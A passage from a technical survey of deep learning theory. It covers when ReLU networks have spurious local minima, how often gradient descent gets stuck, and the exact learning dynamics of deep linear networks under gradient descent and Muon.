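On ordinary data, then, no theorem can make every local minimum of an unmodified ReLU network global. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, proved one for a network that differs less from the original than the linear and coin-flip models do. Their units are leaky, so a closed gate passes on a fraction $s$ of its input. A random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, also multiplies each unit's output on each example. On example $n$, unit $i$ multiplies its input by

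$$a_i^{(n)}=\epsilon_i^{(n)}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the gate is open},\\ s & \text{if it is closed},\end{cases}\qquad s\neq0 .$$

The gate still depends on the input and the weights. Each unit has one noise value $\epsilon_i^{(n)}$ for every training example, and these values stay fixed throughout.

Take a network with $L=2$, $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ hidden units and $N$ examples, and let $e_n$ be its error on example $n$. The theorem concerns differentiable local minima, where no hidden input is exactly zero and small changes to the weights therefore flip no gates. At such a point, setting the derivatives with respect to the first-layer weights to zero gives

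$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n\,a_i^{(n)}x_j^{(n)}=0\qquad\text{for every unit } i \text{ and every input } j .$$

This step divides by the unit's output weight. If that weight is zero, the equation still holds, by the perturbation argument used earlier for linear networks.

There are $d_0d_1$ of these equations, each linear in the $N$ errors. If $N$ of them are independent, which requires $N\leq d_0d_1$, the only solution is $e_1=\dots=e_N=0$. For a fixed pattern of open and closed gates, the coefficients are products of inputs and noise values, up to factors of $s$. When $N\leq d_0d_1$, fewer than $N$ equations are independent only where certain polynomials in the inputs and noise values vanish, and this set has zero volume. There are finitely many gate patterns, so the union of these sets also has zero volume. Thus for almost every choice of inputs and noise, every differentiable local minimum has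 zero error, whatever the targets are.

The condition on width is mild. For the 60,000 MNIST training images of 784 pixels each, 77 hidden units are enough, whereas older guarantees needed about as many hidden units as examples. The leak matters because with $s=0$, an example on which every gate was closed would drop out of all the equations, and nothing would force its error to zero.

The result for deeper networks is weaker, because the signals that reach the last hidden layer depend on the weights below it. If all the weights are zero and $L\geq3$, every coefficient in the equations is zero, so the equations don't restrict the errors. Soudry and Carmon therefore fix the weights of all layers except the last two, at almost any values. If $N\leq d_{L-2}d_{L-1}$, every differentiable local minimum over the weights of the last two layers has zero error. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012,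 meets this condition, with about 17 million weights in the relevant layer and 1.2 million training images. But the theorem doesn't cover the local minima of ordinary training, which adjusts all the layers together.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

The local minima of Yun and colleagues are differentiable, have nonzero errors and exist at any network width. The three-example dataset shows how they are consistent with Soudry and Carmon's theorem. The theorem's network has no biases, so a second input that always equals 1 replaces the hidden bias, and a second hidden unit that always outputs 1, with output weight $-1$, replaces the output bias. The network then has $d_0=2$ inputs and $d_1=2$ hidden units, and the dataset has $N=3$ examples, which satisfies $N\leq d_0d_1$.

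At the linear fit all the gates are open, and without noise every $a_i^{(n)}$ is 1. Each hidden unit then contributes the same two equations,

$$-e_1+e_3=0,\qquad e_1+e_2+e_3=0 .$$

Only two of the four equations are independent, so they hold for any errors in the proportion $1:-2:1$. The errors at the minimum are $-\tfrac16$, $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac16$.

Noise makes the equations of the two units different. If the noise values are nonzero, three of the four equations are independent unless the second unit's noise values are all the same multiple of the first unit's. Values drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never proportional in this way. They are always proportional in a noiseless network with all gates open, because every value is 1. The theorem holds for almost every noise value, and the noiseless network is one of the exceptions. Soudry and Carmon acknowledge that the analysis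 can fail without noise, for example when the gates form a constant pattern.

Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, argue that an infinitesimal amount of noise cannot remove the error at a bad minimum, because the loss is continuous. Instead, either the zero-error minimum must lie at weights that go to infinity, or the bad minimum must move to a point where the loss is not differentiable.

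The example behaves in the way they describe. Set the second unit's noise value at $x=0$ to 1.01 and leave the other five values at 1. The network can now fit the data exactly if its first unit receives $\tfrac12x+50.5$ and its second has an output weight of $-50$:

| $x$ | First unit | Second unit's contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 50 | $-50\cdot1$ | 0 |
| $0$ | 50.5 | $-50\cdot1.01$ | 0 |
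| $1$ | 51 | $-50\cdot1$ | 1 |

Near the old minimum the loss is still about 0.08, and it decreases slowly towards weights about 50 times larger. With a noise value of 1.0001, the output weight would have to be $-5000$. The network also fits the bend in the data only by using the noise. Without it, the same weights compute $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12$.

*When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further gaps. Soudry and Carmon did not show that a zero-error solution exists, and without one their theorem would hold only because there were no differentiable local minima. It is also unclear whether the equations stay independent throughout training. Zhang and colleagues prove that for smooth activation functions and at least $2N/d_0$ hidden units, a zero-error solution exists close to a suitably chosen random start, in a region with no other local minima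 or saddles. However, gradient descent may leave this region, and their assumptions exclude the ReLU.

Soudry and Carmon's experiments suggest that the equations are often independent even without noise. They trained ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer on random data and on parts of MNIST, and the classification error on the training set fell to zero once $d_0d_1$ exceeded $N$. The equations had full rank in all these runs, but sometimes did not in networks with fewer than about 20 units per layer.

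### The volume of the bad regions

Soudry and Hoffer remove the noise. They argue that models with linear units, or with independent random variables in place of units or weights, are too heavily modified to explain why standard networks train so well. Their network has one hidden layer of ordinary or leaky ReLUs, and the targets can be any combination of 0s and 1s. But they assume that the inputs are independent Gaussian variables and that the number of examples tends to infinity.

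They divide the possible first-layer weights into regions within which no gate changes on any training example. All differentiable local minima in the same region have the same errors, so it makes sense to count regions instead of individual minima. The size of a region is the probability that random Gaussian weights fall in it.

Call a region bad if it contains a differentiable local minimum that misclassifies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples. The errors at that minimum satisfy the same equations as before, now without noise. With this many nonzero errors, they can do so only if the table of gates, which has a row for each unit and a column for each example, has a low rank. Random weights very rarely produce such a table. To leading order, the expected total size of the bad regions is at most

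$$\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,N^{3/4}(d_0d_1)^{1/4}\right),\qquad \gamma=0.23\,\varepsilon^{3/4}\ \text{for the ReLU}.$$

The regions that contain global minima have a total size of at least about $\exp(-2N\ln N)$. If $d_0$ lies between $\sqrt N$ and $N$, and the number of weights $d_0d_1$ exceeds $N$ by somewhat more than a factor of $\log^4N$, then with high probability the bad regions are exponentially smaller than the good ones.

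Spurious minima can thus exist at every width and still take up very little of the parameter space. If each hidden unit's weight and bias in the three-example problem are drawn from the same normal distribution, a unit is open on all three examples with probability $\tfrac14$. With ten hidden units, the chance that every unit is open on all three is about one in a million, so training would rarely start in the region that Yun and colleagues use.

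But the chance of ending up in a bad region can differ from the share of the space that bad regions occupy. The lower bound on the good regions' share is also tiny, so a random start may well fall in a region with neither kind of minimum, and the outcome then depends on where descent leads. Soudry and Hoffer acknowledge that bad minima could attract descent from an exponentially large part of the space, and that training might get stuck at points where the loss is not differentiable.

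Their experiments are more direct evidence that training can succeed. They trained small ReLU networks to sort images into two groups, with roughly as many weights as training examples:

| Dataset | Training examples | Hidden units | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 89 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 16 | 0% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64×64 pixels | 1,280,000 | 105 | 0.1% |

### How often training gets stuck

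Gradient descent fails more often on other tasks, even some that look much easier. Świrszcz and colleagues trained networks from many random starting weights to separate the points $(1,0)$ and $(0.2,0.6)$ from $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.2)$. Two hidden ReLU units are enough, but gradient descent succeeded in only 16% of runs with two units, 66% with four and 86% with seven. Adam did worse at almost every width. With three or more sigmoid units, gradient descent always succeeded, so these failures depend on the activation function as well as on the data.

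In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) measured how often training fails when a perfect solution always exists. A teacher network with $k$ hidden ReLU units generates the targets, and a student network with $n$ hidden ReLU units learns them. Each network adds up the outputs of its hidden units. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the expected error over that distribution, so the results don't depend on a particular training set. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended at a spurious minimum.

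| Teacher units | Student the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found | None found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | None found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | None found |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | None found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | Not tested |

A computer run only ever stops near a critical point, so Safran and Shamir needed a further argument to prove that these minima exist. Suppose the gradient at the stopping point has length at most $\epsilon$, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is $\lambda>0$, and $B$ bounds the third derivative in every direction. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction then changes the loss by at least

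$$-\epsilon t+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}t^2-\tfrac{B}{6}t^3 .$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, this is positive at some small distance $r$. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius $r$ than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside. They checked the conditions with arithmetic of guaranteed precision for every teacher size from 6 to 20. For six units, the minimum lies within about $10^{-7}$ of the computed point and has a loss of about 0.025.

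At that minimum, five student units each nearly match a different teacher unit. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a component of $-0.60$ along that teacher's direction. The other five compensate with a component of $0.31$ each along the same direction, which keeps the sixth from turning toward the remaining teacher.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that the number of units pointing the wrong way sorts the minima into families, each with its own loss. They derived equations for the overlaps between the weight vectors of student and teacher, which don't depend on the number of inputs, and followed 10,000 random starts with 17 teacher units:

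| Student units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

Adding one unit eliminates the family of minima with a single wrong-way unit, but not the families with two or more. Safran and Shamir had found no spurious minima with two extra units and conjectured that enough extra units might remove them all. Huang and colleagues did ten times as many runs and found a few with two extra units. The exact percentages also depend on the training method. In the same paper's comparison of optimisers, plain gradient descent with 19 student units reaches the global minimum in 77.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% when the output weights are also trained.

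For some teachers, adding units to the student never removes all the spurious local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units for which every student with three or more hidden units has a spurious local minimum. The proof checker Lean verified the result. Extra units help less than one might expect, because many end up pointing in the same directions. With two inputs, at a critical point with positive output weights, the student's units point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units.

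Zimmermann and colleagues also show that a linear component can remove such minima. They add a skip connection, a trainable linear function of the inputs that goes straight to the output. The reason it helps is that a ReLU is itself half linear:

$$\max(0,z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z .$$

Since $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$, two units that point in opposite directions differ only in their linear part. The skip connection can correct that difference, because $\max(0,-z)+z=\max(0,z)$, so a unit that points the wrong way can still be part of a perfect fit. The theorem assumes that the teacher has positive output weights, that its weight vectors lie in a plane and that the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Every local minimum with non-negative output weights then has zero loss. The plane condition excludes the teachers that Safran and Shamir used, which have six or more units with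 perpendicular weight vectors.

These teacher–student results all assume an infinite supply of Gaussian data. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a single unit can fail on a finite dataset, using two examples whose inputs point in partly opposite directions. The unit starts with an output of zero on one example, whose target is positive. Fitting the other example pushes the weights further from that input, so the unit's output there stays at zero. For random inputs in high dimensions, this arrangement occurs with constant probability.

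A few more units can make such failures rare. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves that about $\log N$ hidden units are enough for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, to reach a global minimum with high probability when each of the $N$ training examples has on the order of $N^2$ inputs. We would expect a logarithm if the main danger is an example on which every unit starts closed. With 20 random units and 1,000 examples, the chance that any example starts this way is at most about 0.1%.

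The requirement on the inputs is severe, since 1,000 examples would each need on the order of a million input features. With that many features in general position, a linear model can fit any targets exactly, so the minima that Yun and colleagues construct are not spurious in that case.

*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that when deep networks are trained with Adam or stochastic gradient descent, the expected loss does not converge in probability to its lowest achievable value. This rules out a general guarantee of reaching the optimum, but training could still usually end at a low loss.

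## How deep linear networks learn over time

We can calculate the whole course of training for a deep linear network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer. In this solution, the network learns the strongest relationship between inputs and targets first, then the next strongest, with plateaus in between. The derivation assumes that the inputs are whitened, the initial weights line up with the data, and the two layers start at the same size. Later work has loosened all three assumptions.

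### One equation per mode

The calculation uses gradient flow. With a dot for the rate of change over time, the two layers follow

$$\dot W_1=W_2^\top\left(YX^\top-W_2W_1XX^\top\right),\qquad \dot W_2=\left(YX^\top-W_2W_1XX^\top\right)W_1^\top .$$

Whitening comes in here. If $XX^\top=I$, the bracket becomes $A_\star-W_2W_1$, where $A_\star=YX^\top$ is the least-squares solution. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of modes,

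$$A_\star=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top,$$

each of which links an input pattern $v_\alpha$ to an output pattern $u_\alpha$ with strength $s_\alpha$. In the earlier example with $A_\star=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, the modes are the two coordinates, with strengths 3 and 1.

All modes pass through the same hidden units, so they usually interfere. Let $b_\alpha=W_1v_\alpha$ be the hidden layer's response to input pattern $\alpha$, and $c_\alpha=W_2^\top u_\alpha$ the weights from the hidden layer to output pattern $\alpha$. Then

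$$\dot b_\alpha=s_\alpha c_\alpha-\sum_\beta(c_\beta\cdot b_\alpha)\,c_\beta,\qquad \dot c_\alpha=s_\alpha b_\alpha-\sum_\beta(b_\beta\cdot c_\alpha)\,b_\beta .$$

The second assumption, alignment, removes the interference. Suppose that $b_\alpha$ and $c_\alpha$ start out pointing in the same direction, and that different modes use perpendicular directions. Every term that couples two modes is then zero and stays zero, so the directions never change. Only the lengths $b$ and $c$ of the two vectors do:

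$$\dot b=c\,(s-bc),\qquad \dot c=b\,(s-bc).$$

The third assumption is balance, $b=c$ at the start. The two equations are then identical, so $b$ and $c$ stay equal, and the network's strength in this mode, $a=bc$, obeys

$$\dot a=2a\,(s-a).$$

Separating the variables and integrating from the initial value $a_0$ gives

$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{a\,(s-a_0)}{a_0\,(s-a)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad a(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}} .$$

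This is a logistic curve, the S-shape that also describes a population growing towards a limit.

### Plateaus, and why one layer has none

Setting $a=s/2$ gives the half-learning time, $\frac{1}{2s}\ln(s/a_0-1)$. With $a_0=0.001$, this time is 1.33 for the mode of strength 3 and 3.45 for the mode of strength 1. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached 1.4% of its final value.

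On the same data, the modes of a model with a single weight matrix instead obey $\dot a=s-a$. Starting from zero, they follow $a(t)=s(1-e^{-t})$, so both reach half their final strength at $t=\ln 2\approx0.69$.

| Time | Two layers: strong mode | Weak mode | Loss | One layer: strong mode | Weak mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
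| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.59 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

The difference comes from the factor $2a$. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamical feedback, meaning that the size of each layer sets how fast the other changes. While both layers are tiny, neither changes much, so a mode grows slowly at first, roughly as $a_0e^{2st}$, and then quickly. The two-layer network's loss stays near 5, drops, and slows down again near 0.5. These are the losses at two of the saddles found earlier for this example.

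A smaller initial value $a_0$ lengthens the plateaus. Each tenfold reduction delays the strong mode by 0.38 and the weak mode by 1.15, so the stages also move further apart.

Without whitening, learning also depends on the variance of the inputs. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) assume only that the input correlations share the singular vectors $v_\alpha$. If mode $\alpha$ has input variance $q_\alpha$ and input–output correlation $s_\alpha$, the two-layer equation becomes $\dot a=2a(s-qa)$ and the one-layer equation $\dot a=s-qa$. The one-layer model now also learns the modes in order, because those with more input variance approach their final values faster, but it still has no plateau. Vasudeva and colleagues cite measurements in which the condition roughly held for image sets such as MNIST and CIFAR. If it fails badly, the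 modes no longer evolve separately, so this solution doesn't apply.

Small random weights become aligned during training, so the alignment assumption doesn't require knowing the modes in advance. While the weights are near zero, the interference terms are negligible, which leaves $\dot b_\alpha=s_\alpha c_\alpha$ and $\dot c_\alpha=s_\alpha b_\alpha$. The sum $b_\alpha+c_\alpha$ then grows as $e^{s_\alpha t}$ and the difference shrinks as $e^{-s_\alpha t}$, so the two vectors soon point the same way and have nearly the same length. In a wide network, the random vectors of different modes are also close to perpendicular.

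Saxe and colleagues checked this on 32 input patterns whose 1,000 output features followed a tree-like hierarchy. Linear networks with small random initial weights followed the formula reasonably well, with some delay from competition between modes. (So did a network with a smooth nonlinearity, though they expected this to depend on the problem.)

### The conserved difference between layers

The lengths $b$ and $c$ stay equal if they start equal, and more generally $c^2-b^2$ never changes during gradient flow. The same holds for the full matrices: with column vectors as inputs,

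$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\text{constant}.$$

With $E=A_\star-W_2W_1$, both terms on the left change at the rate $W_2^\top EW_1^\top+W_1E^\top W_2$, so their difference stays fixed. This requires neither alignment nor whitening. Papers that treat inputs as row vectors, such as Nam and colleagues', write the constant as $W_2W_2^\top-W_1^\top W_1$. Saxe and colleagues trace the conservation to the rescaling symmetry that ReLU networks also have. In their convergence theorem, Arora and colleagues assume that the difference is close to zero.

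The constant matters because it decides what kind of training takes place. Suppose that $c^2-b^2=\lambda$. Since $\dot a=(b^2+c^2)(s-a)$ and $(b^2+c^2)^2=\lambda^2+4a^2$, each aligned mode obeys

$$\dot a=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4a^2}\,(s-a).$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the logistic equation. When $|\lambda|$ is much larger than $s$, the square root is nearly constant, so the mode learns approximately as it would in a one-layer model, but $|\lambda|$ times as fast. The square root is also the mode's part of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. Training is called lazy if the kernel hardly changes and rich if it changes a lot.

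In the following table, the first row starts from $a_0=0.001$. In the other two rows the smaller layer starts at exactly zero.

| $\lambda$ | Half-learning time, $s=3$ | Half-learning time, $s=1$ | Kernel for $s=3$, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.002 to 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.0 to 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 10 to 11.7 |

The plateau is already gone at $\lambda=1$, because one layer is large enough to pass a gradient to the other. At $\lambda=10$, the order of learning has disappeared too.

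Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the case in which the conserved matrix is $\lambda I$, without assuming alignment. They stack $W_1^\top$ on top of $W_2$ to form a matrix $Q$ and follow $QQ^\top$, which contains the network's function and the correlations within each layer. For whitened inputs it obeys a matrix Riccati equation,

$$\frac{d}{dt}QQ^\top=F\,QQ^\top+QQ^\top F-(QQ^\top)^2,\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}I & A_\star^\top\\ A_\star & \tfrac{\lambda}{2}I\end{pmatrix},$$

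a type of equation with a known exact solution. The price is that the hidden layer must be exactly as wide as the input or the output layer, whichever is narrower. They also show that a standard random initialisation approaches the $\lambda I$ form in very wide networks.

Small initial weights make $\lambda$ small, so training is rich. Large initial weights can give either rich or lazy training, so the common claim that they give lazy training is only partly right. If they are independent Gaussians, training is lazy and the hidden features show no trace of the task's structure. But large weights can also be balanced, and Dominé and colleagues prove that a network with $\lambda=0$ ends up with hidden features shaped by the task whatever the initial scale.

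Lazy training through imbalance still involves some feature learning. At $\lambda=10$, the larger weight in the strong mode moves only from 3.16 to 3.29, but the smaller one grows from 0 to 0.91. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime because the small layer learns the task's structure, even though it contributes little to the kernel.

The sign of $\lambda$ can also matter. One example is a network with more inputs than outputs and a hidden layer as narrow as the output. If its first layer starts with the larger weights, its hidden units initially respond to a few arbitrary input directions, which may not be the ones the task requires. The second layer first fits as much of the task as those directions allow, in a lazy phase. The first layer then has to change the directions, in a delayed rich phase that begins later when $|\lambda|$ is larger.

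Balance can also prevent a network from learning a new task. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode of strength 3, and the targets then change sign. With $b=c$, the product $a=b^2$ can't become negative, so gradient flow shrinks both weights and converges to the saddle at zero. If $\lambda\neq0$, the smaller weight can pass through zero while the larger one keeps the gradient nonzero, and the network learns the reversed task.

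Whether the initial weights count as large or small also depends on the size of the problem. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) expands the expected loss as a power series in time and examines which terms dominate in large models. When a two-layer linear network of width $H$ learns the $p\times p$ identity matrix from random weights of variance $\sigma^2$, the regimes meet where $p$, $H$ and $1/\sigma^2$ grow in proportion. If the initial weights are much larger than this scaling implies, the target is negligible at first, and the network spends most of its training shrinking its own random output. If the two layers must share weights, there is no lazy limit.

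### A bias towards low rank

A network with small initial weights learns the modes in order, so it passes through approximations of increasing rank. In the example, the product at $t=2$ is about $\mathrm{diag}(2.95,0.05)$, close to the best rank-1 fit. If training continues, the network also learns the weak mode, provided the hidden layer is wide enough for both.

When the data determine $A_\star$ completely, as they do here, the bias affects only the route, so it matters only if somebody stops training early. It affects the destination when many solutions fit equally well. Suppose we know three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix, all equal to 1, and train a linear network's product on those three. A one-layer model that starts from zero never changes the missing entry, because no gradient reaches it, and ends with

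$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2. A two-layer network with very small random weights ends close to a missing entry of 1, which gives rank 1.

The reason is again the order of growth. When the product is zero, the loss falls fastest in the direction of the matrix above, whose singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. The product grows almost entirely along the stronger of the two singular directions and stays nearly rank-1 until it fits the three known entries. The only rank-1 matrix with those entries has a 1 as the missing entry. With larger initial weights, the second direction has time to grow before the loss reaches zero, and the missing entry can end up with a different value.

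If the layers are balanced, meaning $W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top$, both have the same rank as their product. A classifier with ten outputs therefore uses at most ten directions of its hidden layer, however wide that layer is. Nam and colleagues use this argument to explain neural collapse, the observation that the last hidden features of trained classifiers shrink to about as many directions as there are classes.

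### What more layers add

The equation for a mode extends to any depth if all $L$ layers start aligned and equal. Let each layer contribute a factor $w$, so that $a=w^L$. By the chain rule $\dot w=w^{L-1}(s-a)$, and therefore

$$\dot a=L\,a^{2-2/L}\,(s-a),$$

the form in which Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, give it. At $L=1$ the power of $a$ disappears. At $L=2$ it is $a$ itself, and at $L=3$ it is $a^{4/3}$, which is much smaller when $a$ is small. The table gives half-learning times for the modes of strength 3 and 1.

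| $L$ | Start at $10^{-3}$: $s=3$ | $s=1$ | Start at $10^{-6}$: $s=3$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.15 | 33.1 | 99.2 |

The plateau lengthens with the logarithm of $1/a_0$ in a two-layer network but with the cube root of $1/a_0$ in a three-layer one, so the three-layer plateau soon becomes much longer as $a_0$ shrinks. The stages also separate more cleanly with three layers. If the modes start at $10^{-3}$, then when the strong mode is half learned, the weak mode has reached 1.4% of its final value with two layers but only 0.3% with three. Depth therefore strengthens the bias toward low rank but also lengthens the plateau.

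These long delays occur when the product of the layers' weights starts out tiny. Saxe and colleagues found other starting weights, including random orthogonal matrices, for which even very deep linear networks take only a finite amount longer to learn than shallow ones.

### Sequential learning depends on the optimiser

The results so far all use gradient descent, and the order of learning depends on that choice. Muon, an optimiser published in 2024, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and changes its singular values. If the gradient is $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's update is approximately $UV^\top$, so it moves equally far in every singular direction that the gradient contains. DeepSeek used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026).

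For the theory, researchers study spectral gradient descent, an idealisation of Muon that has no momentum and computes $UV^\top$ exactly. Vasudeva and colleagues solved it for linear networks, and Dragutinović and colleagues give a proof for two layers with whitened inputs and aligned, vanishingly small initial weights. Those are the assumptions behind the logistic curve, but the answer is different. Every layer's strength in every unfinished mode now grows at speed 1, so that $b=c=\min(t,\sqrt s)$ and

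$$a(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

All modes grow together, and the weaker ones finish first. In the example, the product reaches $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ at $t=1$, when the weak mode is complete, and the strong mode finishes at $t=\sqrt3\approx1.73$. These times can't be compared with those for gradient flow, because the update has a fixed size. The product never comes near $\mathrm{diag}(3,0)$, the saddle where gradient flow slows down.

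Vasudeva and colleagues show that under spectral descent, a mode of strength $s$ in an $L$-layer network finishes learning at time $s^{1/L}$. In the example, the strong mode takes 3 times as long as the weak one at $L=1$, 1.73 times as long at $L=2$, and 1.44 times as long at $L=3$. Depth therefore brings the finishing times closer together, whereas under gradient flow it spreads them out.

Making the singular values equal to one another removes the order. Dividing the whole gradient by its length does not, because normalised gradient descent follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent, at a different speed.

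Two qualifications apply to the exact solution. Once a mode is complete, a computer's finite steps leave a small error in it, and spectral descent amplifies that error into a full-sized step. Dragutinović and colleagues saw completed modes oscillate as a result, even with momentum. When Vasudeva and colleagues also dropped the condition on the data and used finite samples with random starts, full Muon still learned the modes at similar rates.

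Whether it helps to learn all modes at the same rate depends on what the weak modes contain. In the data model of Vasudeva and colleagues, each class is a cluster, and the strength of its mode is proportional to the class's frequency. Gradient descent learns common classes first, so spectral descent has lower error on rare classes if training stops early. Both methods eventually reach the same solution.

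Dragutinović and colleagues built a task on which the order helps. Their linear network has seven input sources and seven output sources, each with its own layer of weights, and one shared middle layer. Every source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network has to map each number to a fixed vector. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of sources. Stochastic gradient descent found a solution that also worked for the 35 unseen pairings, with a middle layer of approximate rank 4. Spectral descent fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the others, and its middle layer had a much higher effective rank.

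The proposed explanation is that a mode shared by many pairings receives a gradient from all of them. Under gradient descent, it therefore grows faster than modes that serve a single pairing, and it fits the pairings before those modes develop. Spectral descent removes this advantage in growth rate.

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) also concludes that Muon is not biased towards low rank. In a regression model with too few measurements to determine a unique answer, the paper identifies a condition under which the nonzero singular values become more equal during training. So the low-rank bias comes from combining small weights with gradient descent, not from deep linear networks themselves.

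### What researchers now calculate with these models

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses the exact solutions to explain how a network comes to represent a concept as a direction. In such a representation, changing the concept shifts the hidden features in the same way in every context, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The paper measures this with an abstraction score, the cosine of the angle between two such steps, which is 1 when they are parallel.

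Their data combine two shapes with two colours. One mode separates squares from circles. Another, the interaction mode, separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, and it is the one that makes the shape direction differ between colours. If $\nu$ is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, the score is $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$. For $L=2$ the hidden layer's final score is

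$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the ratios in the inputs and in the targets. With $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=\tfrac14$, the inputs have a score of 0, the targets 0.6 and the trained hidden layer $\tfrac13$.

The initial scale doesn't affect this final value, but it does affect how the score reaches it. If $\nu_x\nu_y<1$ and the weights start very small, the network learns the shape mode long before the interaction mode. Its score rises almost to 1, stays there for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial scale, and then falls to $\tfrac13$. Someone who stopped training while the score was near 1 would conclude that the representation was perfectly abstract.

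Yang and colleagues reach this by replacing two of the original assumptions. They keep the output layer at its best fit to the current hidden features, as if it learned infinitely fast, instead of balancing the two layers. They also assume that the data are symmetric enough for the shape, colour and interaction modes to separate. For deeper networks, they again assume balance, this time between the hidden layers, and the final score moves from the inputs' score towards the targets' score as depth increases. In the example it is 0.50 at $L=5$. With ReLU units, the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

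Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, need neither whitened inputs nor aligned weights, because they follow only the first gradient step. They assume infinitely wide layers, random initial weights and a single output. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between the $n$ training inputs, $y$ the vector of targets and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step, the similarities between the features in hidden layer $\ell$ are

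$$K+\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\,K\,yy^\top K .$$

The added term has rank 1 and points towards the targets. It is 5 times as large in the second hidden layer as in the first, and 55 times as large in the fifth.

They then fit a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, to the new features. Using these features instead of the original inputs multiplies every prediction by the same number, which is at least 1. This partly undoes the shrinkage from the penalty but also amplifies noise. It can improve predictions if the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the targets depend on that direction. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and penalty predicts better than the best ridge regression on the original inputs, even though the new features depend on the targets.

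Gusev and colleagues looked at classification from extremely small initial weights and found that accuracy can rise, collapse and recover while the loss only ever falls. They call this the accuracy well. With two layers and whitened inputs, the average product early in training is proportional to

$$\sum_\alpha\sinh(2s_\alpha t)\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

For small $t$ this is close to $2tA_\star$, so all modes are present in the right proportions. Since a classifier only compares its outputs, it can already be as accurate as the full solution while its outputs are still tiny. Later the strongest mode dominates. For modes of strengths 3 and 1, the ratio between them is 3.2 at $t=0.1$ and 56 at $t=1$. A classifier that depends on one mode may confuse most of the classes, and its accuracy recovers only when the other modes catch up. A one-layer model avoids this drop in accuracy if $A_\star$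 classifies every training example correctly.

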